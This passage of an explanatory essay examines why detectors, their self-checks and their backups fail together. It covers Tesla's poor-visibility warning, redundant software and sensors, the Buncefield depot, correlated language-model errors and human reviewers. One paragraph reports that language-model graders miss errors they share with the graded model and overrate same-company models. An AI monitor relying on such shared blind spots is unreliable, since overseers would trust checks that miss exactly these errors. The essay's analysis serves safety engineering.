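In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with blur, fog, noise and other effects. When they added even light noise, the check on image properties let no errors through because it rejected practically every image, including the 68% that the detector had handled correctly. In the heaviest fog it rejected 95% of images, although the detector was right about 71% of them. A frosted-glass effect at medium strength raised the detector's error rate to 39%, but the check caught less than a sixth of those errors.

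Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable in such conditions because they are rare. That is reasonable for a faulty camera but less so in fog, when pilots most need help finding a runway. Dario and colleagues concede that the overall loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The fog results illustrate an objection that Joris Guérin and others made to out-of-distribution detection in 2023, which is that unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones a detector gets wrong. A detector may work well on an image unlike any in its training data and fail on one that looks ordinary, so even a perfect test for unfamiliarity would catch only some of the misses.

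Suppose 100 of every 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector misses a person in 30% of the unfamiliar images and 5% of the familiar ones. That makes 30 misses in unfamiliar images and 45 in familiar ones. A self-check that rejected every unfamiliar image and no others would catch 30 of the 75 misses, or 40%, but it would also reject 70 images that the detector had handled correctly.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested ways to notice when a detector has missed people in photographs. They adapted several methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and compared them with a model they trained to predict misses. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test photographs. The researchers set each method to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everybody, then measured the share of people the detector found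 in the photographs the method accepted. That share was 84.5% with the miss predictor, but 65.1% to 65.5% with three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which was hardly better than rejecting photographs at random.

The miss predictor uses two descriptions of each photograph. One comes from the detector's internal values and the other from DINO, a general-purpose image model that learned from unlabelled pictures. Further layers turn each description into a list of 64 numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the system calculates how closely they point in the same direction:

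$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Training pushes the similarity towards 1 when the detector finds everybody and lowers it when the detector misses someone. In use, the system accepts a photograph only if the similarity is above 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost never have a similarity close to that, so the designers expected the system to warn by default when given something meaningless to either model.

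The improvement from 64.3% to 84.5% came from the self-check removing photographs in which the detector did badly, not from the detector finding more people. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the remaining photographs. The paper doesn't tabulate how many photographs the check rejected, and a designer would need that figure to know how often a car would have to slow down or ask for help.

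The photographs contain four people on average, and the researchers labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed any of them. A photograph of a crowd is therefore more likely to be labelled unsafe than one of a lone pedestrian, so the model may succeed partly by recognising crowds. All the photographs appear to contain at least one person, so the test doesn't show how often the check would warn on an empty road.

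Performance fell sharply on unfamiliar material such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos. It held up much better in bad weather, where the detector found 71.4% of the people in accepted images, compared with 66.1% without the self-check. Averaged over six unfamiliar collections, including bad weather, the figures were 34.2% and 29.1%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for new kinds of image as well, but its results contradict this. The detector found only 12% of the people in tattoo images, even among those the check accepted, so the system did not reliably warn by default. On sketches, one of the methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did better than the miss predictor (34.1% against 29.5%).

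A defender of out-of-distribution detection could point to the sketches and argue that a system should use both methods. Dario and colleagues make a similar case for first filtering out clearly unfamiliar images, then looking for signs of error in the rest. Another defence is precaution. If nobody has tested the detector in fog, its operator has no evidence that it works there, so rejecting foggy images is prudent even if most outputs would have been correct. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a 2025 method from Birk Torpmann-Hagen and others that uses unfamiliarity scores to estimate how large the detector's error is likely to be, instead of rejecting every unfamiliar input.

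The argument from precaution justifies using these scores to keep a detector within its tested conditions. However, the scores probably won't reveal most misses, because many happen within those conditions.

### Tesla's warning for poor visibility

Tesla has sold the public, on a large scale, a driving system that is meant to detect when its own cameras are impaired. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its cars and rely only on cameras. It also added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

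The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by 18 March 2026. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto reports that six additional crashes are under review.

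Tesla began developing an update to the self-check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The agency also suspects that nine is an undercount. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes. In a separate inquiry into late crash reports, Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had since fixed (NHTSA, 2025). A car may also send no data if a crash destroys its communications equipment, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office in June 2026. Outsiders can check little of this, because nearly all of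 the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were redacted or were requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

These findings show that the self-check can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but not how often. Nobody has published how many times the cameras were impaired, or how many warnings came in time. None of the nine reports came from a driver's complaint to the agency. A driver who meets glare, gets no warning and doesn't crash may never realise that the self-check failed.

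NHTSA responded to the findings by upgrading the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. According to Digital Trends, it covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) says it is focusing on whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond. On 2 July it sent Tesla 24 further requests, and Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that one of them concerns this internal document. The document is not public, and Playtech.ro's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* rightly notes that its title proves nothing.

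Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it more time for some of them. Digital Trends' mid-October account mentions no outcome.

### What has to happen after a warning

A warning prevents harm only if someone or something can respond in time. At 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour), a driver who takes three seconds to react travels 90 metres before braking, and firm braking takes another 75 metres. The warning therefore has to come at least 165 metres before a stationary obstacle, or five and a half seconds before the car would reach it at that speed. The late warnings that NHTSA described were little more useful than no warning.

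Yang and Wang distinguish three kinds of response: stopping safely, switching to a backup, and continuing more cautiously, for example at a lower speed. The right choice depends on what the system is doing. A pilot can abandon a landing and try again. If glare blinds a pool camera, a lifeguard can watch that part of the pool until the sun moves. A car on a motorway has no equally easy option, because stopping in its lane may cause a crash, and to pull over it must find a gap in the traffic using the cameras that have just failed.

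The fallback must therefore not depend on whatever triggered the warning, and it must work for as long as the problem lasts. A system can handle one rejected image by assuming that objects have kept moving as before, but glare and fog affect many images in a row. If the detector were unavailable as often as in the landing experiment, the fallback would be part of normal operation, and its safety would matter almost as much as the detector's.

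Designers may also be tempted to make warnings less noticeable when many of them are needless. ifeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relies on Electrek, reports that Tesla changed its degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the sound. NHTSA has asked about this change. A quieter alert makes needless warnings less annoying, but drivers can also more easily overlook a real one.

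### The self-check's own misses

A self-check misses events too, so engineers need to know how often. If the detector misses a share $p$ of events, and the self-check gives no useful warning for a share $q$ of those misses, then

$$\text{share of events missed without warning} = p \times q.$$

If the detector misses one event in 100 and the self-check fails on one miss in ten, the system misses one event in 1,000 without warning. The one-in-ten rate must be measured on events the detector actually missed. A self-check might warn in 90% of all foggy scenes and still fail in most of those where the detector misses a pedestrian, since the same fog can cause both to fail.

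Measuring $q$ takes many events. By the rule of three, testers need to see the self-check give a useful warning on all of 30 detector misses to be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in ten. If the detector misses one event in 100, collecting 30 misses takes about 3,000 real events. Testers would need the same number to show directly that the whole system misses fewer than one in 1,000, so a self-check may make the system safer without making a low miss rate easier to prove.

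Testers can collect misses faster by causing them. Covering a camera lens takes a minute and shows whether the warning reaches the person who has to act on it. Testers can also use a bright lamp or artificial fog, but each result applies only to the cause tested. Misses on ordinary-looking data are much harder to stage, because nobody knows in advance which images will produce them. Testers have to find these misses in recordings of real events. They have to repeat the work when the developers retrain the detector, because a model that predicts the old detector's misses may not recognise those of the new one.

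## Whether a second detector catches what the first one misses

When one detector isn't reliable enough, a designer can add a second one for the same event. If each misses one event in 100 and their misses are independent, only one event in 10,000 will get past both.

### Voting rules

The benefit of a second detector depends on how the system combines the two outputs. The table assumes independent detectors that each miss 1% of events and raise a false alarm in 5% of non-events.

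| Rule | Misses per 10,000 events | False alarms per 10,000 non-events |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 100 | 500 |
| Alarm if either of two reports an event | 1 | 975 |
| Alarm only if both report it | 199 | 25 |
| Alarm if at least two of three report it | 3 | 73 |

If either detector can raise the alarm, misses fall sharply but false alarms almost double. Nuclear plant designers accept this trade-off because a needless shutdown is expensive but safe. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes plants with parallel channels of different design, each of which can shut the reactor down by itself.

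If both detectors must agree to raise an alarm, misses almost double. A school that adds a second detector to reduce false alarms will usually require this agreement. The same rule applies in any system where a person must confirm an alarm before anyone responds.

Some systems compare the outputs of two programs and go to a safe state when they disagree. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when this happened. When detectors can only report an event or report nothing, a disagreement means that one of the two has reported an event, so responding to disagreements works like letting either detector raise the alarm. If both miss the event, their outputs agree and the comparison does not trigger the safe state.

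### Why misses coincide

The figures in the table assume that the detectors miss signals independently, and there is a general reason to doubt this. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered programs that different people write separately to do the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so separate programs tend to fail on the same ones.

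Applied to detectors, let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a separately built detector misses event $x$. For any one event, two such detectors both miss it with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all events, this gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The squared average would be the joint miss rate if the detectors missed events independently. The variance measures how much events differ in difficulty, and it can only increase the joint miss rate. It is zero only if every event is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

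Suppose a detector misses 99% of events with probability 0.001, because they are easy, and the remaining 1% with probability 0.9. On average it misses

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 1.0\%$$

of events. Two separately built detectors both miss

$$0.99 \times 0.001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.81\%.$$

The second detector therefore removes only about a fifth of the misses. Both detectors miss the same event 81 times as often as they would if their misses were independent, even though no one copied anyone else's work. If more detectors of the same kind were added, and an alarm sounded whenever any of them reported an event, it would take 44 to reach one miss in 10,000.

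A majority vote among three detectors helps even less. The vote misses a hard event with probability 0.972, compared with 0.9 for a single detector. It removes nearly all the misses on easy events, but those misses were few, so the overall miss rate falls only from 1.0% to 0.97%.

In Eckhardt and Lee's own, less extreme example, programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. If the failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because the inputs vary in difficulty, reaching that rate would take 17 programs.

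### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After every program had passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

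The programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07%, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The results for particular pairs of programs show that a designer who picked the most reliable partner could easily have chosen a worse pair. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them, so it would have been worthless as a backup. Another California program failed 9,656 times, about ten times as often as the first, but on only 36 of the 323. A third failed 260 times, never on the same input as any Virginia program.

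Some of the shared mistakes came from the problem itself. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer, working separately, forgot to check for 180 degrees.

The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) was a leading advocate of writing several versions. He and some of his former students argued that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. They said a stricter process would have removed most of the faults, and that UCLA's own experiment had given different results.

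In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that they found no evidence that the UCLA study tested independence. The study counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which used a process much like UCLA's and whose results also led researchers to reject independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that experiment. The reply is one side's account, but it is convincing on independence because the NASA experiment produced data, while the critics offered a conjecture about what better programming would achieve.

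Several versions still did better than one. Majority votes among three of the 27 programs failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, likewise conclude that separate versions bring some gain but that its size is disputed. They also report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations in which engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

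### Buncefield, 2005

Physical devices can fail together even if they work in different ways. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room, and a separate switch was supposed to sound an alarm and shut off the flow if the level rose too high.

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the accident, explains how both the gauge and the switch failed. The gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning while the tank went on filling. The gauge's three alarms were set at different levels, but all used the same stuck reading. The switch didn't work either. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the contractor's staff hadn't fitted one, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. Petrol began to overflow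 at about 5:37, and over 250,000 litres had escaped before the vapour exploded just after six. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

The switch's missing padlock could not have caused the gauge to stick, but the same people looked after both devices. One contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the depot had no effective way of recording faults. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, but the operations manager didn't know how often it was sticking. As the gauge became less reliable, the depot depended more on the switch, which staff often left disabled after testing. The Competent Authority found that management had never examined the two weaknesses together.

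If each device had failed one time in 100, a calculation that assumed independent failures would have given a rate of one overflow in 10,000 dangerous fillings. With the switch out of action, the actual rate would have been one in 100.

### The beta factor

Engineers usually allow for common-cause failures with a beta factor, written $\beta$. It is the share of one device's failures that also disable the other. If each device fails with probability $p$, then

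$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 5\%$, this comes to about 0.0006, or one failure in 1,700 demands instead of one in 10,000. Because of the term $\beta p$, a second device with this beta can't reduce failures by more than a factor of 20, however rarely it fails from other causes.

IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating beta. It covers factors such as how far apart the devices are, whether they use different technology and who maintains them. For sensors, the resulting estimate is between 1% and 10%.

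Those values are for conventional equipment and could be badly wrong for two learned detectors. In the example where 1% of events are hard, beta would have to be about 81%. An engineer who assumed 5% would expect both detectors to miss about six events in 10,000, but both would actually miss 81.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Recent studies of language models suggest that learned systems from different companies often share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%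 expected by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. We would expect this if better models solve the easy questions first and are left with the same hard ones. Replacing both detectors with better ones may therefore make their errors less independent.

These percentages aren't joint miss rates, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. Two models may also give the same wrong answer simply because one option is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match anyway. This helps a designer avoid pairing models whose errors are unusually similar, but not with questions that every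 model gets wrong, and those misses are just as harmful to someone relying on an alarm.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, comes closer to measuring a joint miss rate. It reports that the best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. If each model were right only 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be correct on more than 99% of questions. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, which would practically never happen with independent errors.

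The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding their answers in sources, because voting can't recover a correct answer that only a few models give. This seems right for multiple-choice questions, but an alarm system can respond whenever any one detector reports an event. That rule would catch events that only one of 15 detectors picks up, but it would also pass on the false alarms of all 15.

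Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from other research as typical for human forecasters. Averaging three equally good and unbiased forecasters reduces the average squared error by only about 15% when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, but by over 50% when the correlation is 0.2.

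Even the human range would be a problem for rare misses. If two detectors each miss a share $p$ of events, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two detectors each miss 1% of events and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, both miss about one event in 900, roughly 11 times the rate if their misses were independent.

A language model that checks another model's work has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others on questions with known answers. A grader that made the same mistake as the model it was grading marked the mistake as correct. As a result, every grader overrated models less accurate than itself, often by more when they came from its own company. These were exam questions, so the size of the effect may differ in live monitoring. Still, a language model used as a monitor is likely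 to overlook errors it would make itself.

Programs written by AI also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents that used different models and programming languages. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students' programs, but still large.

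### Shared training data

Two detectors trained on the same examples tend to inherit the same gaps. If hospital records leave out the sepsis cases that doctors overlooked, for example, every model trained on those records will have that gap, whoever builds it. Developers may also start from the same general-purpose model and adapt it to their own tasks.

How much of the correlation comes from shared training data is unclear. Among the 349 models that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing an architecture raised agreement on errors by about eight percentage points, and sharing a company raised it by about seven. Neither figure isolates the effect of training data, because companies reuse methods as well as data. Buying from different vendors also doesn't guarantee that two models will make different errors. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9%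 of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Running the same detector on two cameras may still help a little. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly changed inputs that had made some of the Knight and Leveson programs fail. Depending on the fault, the program failed again from 0% to 99% of the time. Similarly, a second camera will help if a pillar blocked the first one's view, but not if the detector has never learned to recognise a person in reflective strips.

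### Different sensors

Detectors that use different kinds of sensor may find different events hard. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their miss probabilities for each event, with averages $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If 1% of events are again hard for each detector, but no event is hard for both, the two together miss only about one event in 53,000, which is fewer than they would miss if their misses were independent.

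In cars, a second sensor might catch what the first one misses, because different types of sensor work in different conditions. A camera needs light, while radar and lidar send out their own signals and work in the dark. Radar also works well in fog, but it detects pedestrians less clearly than cars and shows little of an object's shape. Thick fog scatters both visible light and lidar's laser, so lidar complements a camera better at night than in fog.

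Real cases show that extra sensors aren't enough. In Tempe, the cameras, radar and lidar on Uber's test car all fed a single program, so none of them could make up for its mistakes. The Volvo's own emergency brakes, which Uber had switched off, were much closer to a real second channel because they had their own radar and software.

In the insurers' test of high-visibility clothing, having a second type of sensor did not prevent misses. The Honda and Mazda that failed to slow for a dummy in reflective strips both have radar as well as a camera, while the Subaru, which hit a dummy only once, uses two forward-facing cameras. Three cars are too few to show that radar makes no difference. The software may ignore the radar's detection of a pedestrian unless the camera confirms it, which could explain the misses. Under this both-must-agree rule, a second sensor can only add misses.

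Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 doesn't establish how much radar helps either. Nine crashes in poor visibility can't show this without a crash rate for similar cars that kept radar. A designer needs to know what share of the camera's misses the radar also misses, and none of these cases provides that figure.

### Measuring joint misses

To measure joint misses, testers have to run both detectors on the same real events and count those that neither reports. Suppose a hospital runs two sepsis models silently on 1,000 patients who are known to have had sepsis. One model misses 100 of them and the other misses 120. If the misses were independent, both models would be expected to miss the same 12 patients, but they actually both miss 60. Adding the less accurate model would therefore reduce misses from 10% to 6%. Because of sampling error, the true joint rate could be nearly 8%, and a cautious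 safety case should use that figure.

As with a single detector, the list of real events has to come from a source other than the detectors being tested. Knight and Leveson criticised a popular shortcut in which testers run two programs side by side and assume the answer is right whenever the programs agree. With detectors, this shortcut can't reveal an event that both miss, because both report that nothing happened.

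Testers could borrow a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals live in an area, but it also assumes that the two detectors are independent. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With detectors, if one finds $n_1$ events, the other finds $n_2$, and both find $m$, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2 / m$. Testers who applied this formula to 10,000 events in the example with 1% hard events would conclude that the detectors jointly missed none, when they actually missed 81.

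The hospital should also compare the pair with a single model set to a lower threshold. Letting either model raise the alarm will increase false alarms, but lowering one model's threshold would also catch more cases and produce more false alarms. The second model's benefit is therefore only the additional misses it prevents compared with a lower threshold that produces the same number of false alarms.

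Both detectors may fail in a particular condition, such as fog, without the overall figure showing it. Testers therefore need to count misses separately in the conditions most likely to defeat both. They also need to look for shared parts that tests on stored recordings won't cover. Two detectors that share a power supply, a network or a careless maintenance contractor can stop working at the same time, as the devices at Buncefield did.

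A very low miss rate is as hard to measure for a pair of detectors as for one. Showing that a pair misses fewer than one event in 10,000 takes about 30,000 events with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at rates this low, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak. A hospital can collect enough sepsis cases to measure a modest benefit from a second model. A school with two gun detectors can't collect enough shootings to do the same, so it should plan as if the pair were no more reliable than its staged tests have shown, and check that the two detectors don't depend on the same camera.

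## Whether people catch what the machine misses

When nobody can show that a detector is reliable enough, designers usually have a person back it up. Lifeguards watch the pool, radiologists read the mammograms, and office staff respond to requests from driverless taxis. The person is in effect a second detector, so reliability again depends on how many events both miss. Unlike a second camera, though, a person works differently depending on whether the first detector has raised an alarm.

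A person can also overrule a machine that was right. Suppose the machine misses a share $m$ of events, the person fails to notice a share $h$ of those misses, and the person wrongly dismisses a share $d$ of the machine's correct alarms. Then

$$\text{share of events with no response} = m\,h + (1-m)\,d.$$

If the machine misses 10% of events and the person notices 80% of those misses, 2% of events get no response. If the person notices 20% of the misses, 8% of events get no response. If the same person also dismisses 5% of the correct alarms, that rises to 12.5%, which is more than the 10% the machine would miss alone.

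The people who review Omnilert's gun alerts see a picture only after the software has flagged something, so they cannot catch a gun that the software misses, and $h$ is 100% by design.

### Steady automation and divided attention

People check an automated system less when its reliability stays constant and they have other work to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed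 than people with the changing one.

Some of the people with the constant routine had one that performed poorly throughout, so high reliability wasn't the only cause, and steadiness seems to have mattered too. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people were very efficient at noticing the misses, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that a lifeguard who also has to teach a class is more likely to overlook an alarm's failure to sound than one who only watches the water.

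The experiment had to fit enough malfunctions into two hours to measure anything, so it can't show how people behave when the first miss comes after a year of uneventful work. Over longer periods, even people with a single task can still miss failures, as the safety driver in Tempe did with little to do except watch the road.

### Rare events

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs of objects. People missed the tool far more often when few of the images contained one. Haste may be part of the reason, because people who mostly answer "nothing there" start to answer too soon. Letting them correct their last answer can remove the effect in some tasks, but it didn't in searches of realistic X-ray images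 of luggage.

The best evidence from routine practice comes from a breast screening service in an American hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study. Half the cases in this session had cancer, and the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers.

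The 15 missed cancers were visible, because in the later session all six readers found the same seven and at least one reader found each of the other eight. But besides having a different share of cancers, the later session had no effect on anyone's treatment. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real. That seems right, but people may also be more willing to call something suspicious when a mistake can't send a healthy woman for further tests. False alarms were somewhat more common in the later session (27% against 20%), although the difference could be due to chance.

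The effect seems even stronger for the rarest targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Training doesn't remove the effect, since Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in security officers too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also cites research in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when the hazards became rare.

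A good detector makes theEVENTS it misses harder for a human checker to find, because they are rarer among the unflagged cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are real events, and the detector flags 90 of them along with 5% of the non-events. The 9,415 unflagged cases include ten events, or about one in 940, compared with one in 100 originally. If a better detector flagged 99 of the events and the same share of non-events, the checker would have to find one event among more than 9,400 cases.

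### False alarms and silence

Joachim Meyer distinguishes between complying with an alarm, by acting when it sounds, and relying on it, by taking no precautions when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses that people know about mainly reduce reliance. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this with people who flew a simulated drone and had an imperfect alarm to help them watch its gauges. When the alarm gave many false warnings, people responded to it more slowly. When it missed faults, they watched the gauges more closely, which left less attention for their other tasks. Later experiments found that false alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance.

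Both reactions are partly reasonable. In the example at the start, one case in 1,000 was a real event, and at the lower threshold one alarm in 57 was correct. A nurse who has answered 50 false alarms has good reason to finish another task before answering the next one. It also makes sense to spend less time on the cases with no alarm, since only about one in 9,500 of them was a real event. But a safety case may depend on the same nurse catching the ten real events among those cases.

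The drone experiment also shows that people can compensate for misses when they know about them. The participants could learn from experience that the alarm was unreliable. Hospital staff seldom can, because most misses go unnoticed. Every false alarm is obvious, so staff will tend to learn that the alarm is a nuisance before they learn that it misses things.

Experts may benefit less from a detector that marks too much. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* compared two settings of software that marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays, one favouring sensitivity and the other specificity. Less experienced readers found significantly more abnormalities with either setting. Experts improved significantly only with the setting that favoured specificity, possibly because the many marks from the other setting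 led them to give the software less weight. If so, a hospital that lowers the threshold so that the software misses fewer abnormalities could gain less than it expects.

### Loss of skill

People who use a detector for months may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) studied this in Polish doctors who had begun using software during colonoscopies to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared only colonoscopies done without the software, from before and after it was introduced. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

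If the software caused the whole difference, doctors working without it would now overlook adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients, or about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, and according to Scimex, the researchers stress the limits of such a design. Anything else that changed at the clinics over the same period could have contributed. The clinics may also have used the software more for some kinds of patient than others, so that fewer of those examined without it had adenomas. That would lower the detection rate even if doctors overlooked no more adenomas than before.

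A study by Okumura and others suggests otherwise, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on it, calls the results "a reassuring signal". The study followed doctors from 2021 to 2023 at a centre where half of the endoscopy units had the software and patients were divided equally between the rooms. Comparing rooms over the same period is better than comparing results before and after the software arrived, but the study is still observational and covers only one centre. Skill loss is therefore plausible but unproven. It would matter most where a person has to take over when the detector fails.

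### Readers with an imperfect detector

Despite these mechanisms, people can do better overall with a detector that misses things than without one. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, the software alone found 71.0% of the liver tumours that had spread from bowel cancer. It did better on tumours of at least 10 millimetres (85.3%) and poorly on those under 5 millimetres. With its help, radiologists who marked only the tumours they suspected of being cancer still found more, raised no more false alarms, and read the scans faster. One reason may be that people tend to stop searching after they find something obvious, and the software's marks sent them back to look for more.

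The result was slightly worse in *Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI*, which tested three radiologists on 76 cancers no larger than a centimetre. They missed the cancer in 24 of 228 readings without the software and 30 with it, for an average sensitivity of 89.5% and 86.8% respectively. One radiologist accounted for five of the six extra misses. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms with the software, an average of 0.18 instead of 0.33. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study can't show whether the software made the radiologists less careful.

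Neither result separates the cancers that the software found from those it missed. Suppose radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers alone and 85 with the software. The software's marks might have led them to nine extra cancers, while the absence of a mark led them to overlook four they would have caught alone. They would then be catching fewer of the cancers the software misses, and a safety case that assumes they miss only 20% of those would be too optimistic.

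### Austin, 12 January 2026

In Austin, Texas, a person cleared a driverless car to drive on after it had correctly stopped for a school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

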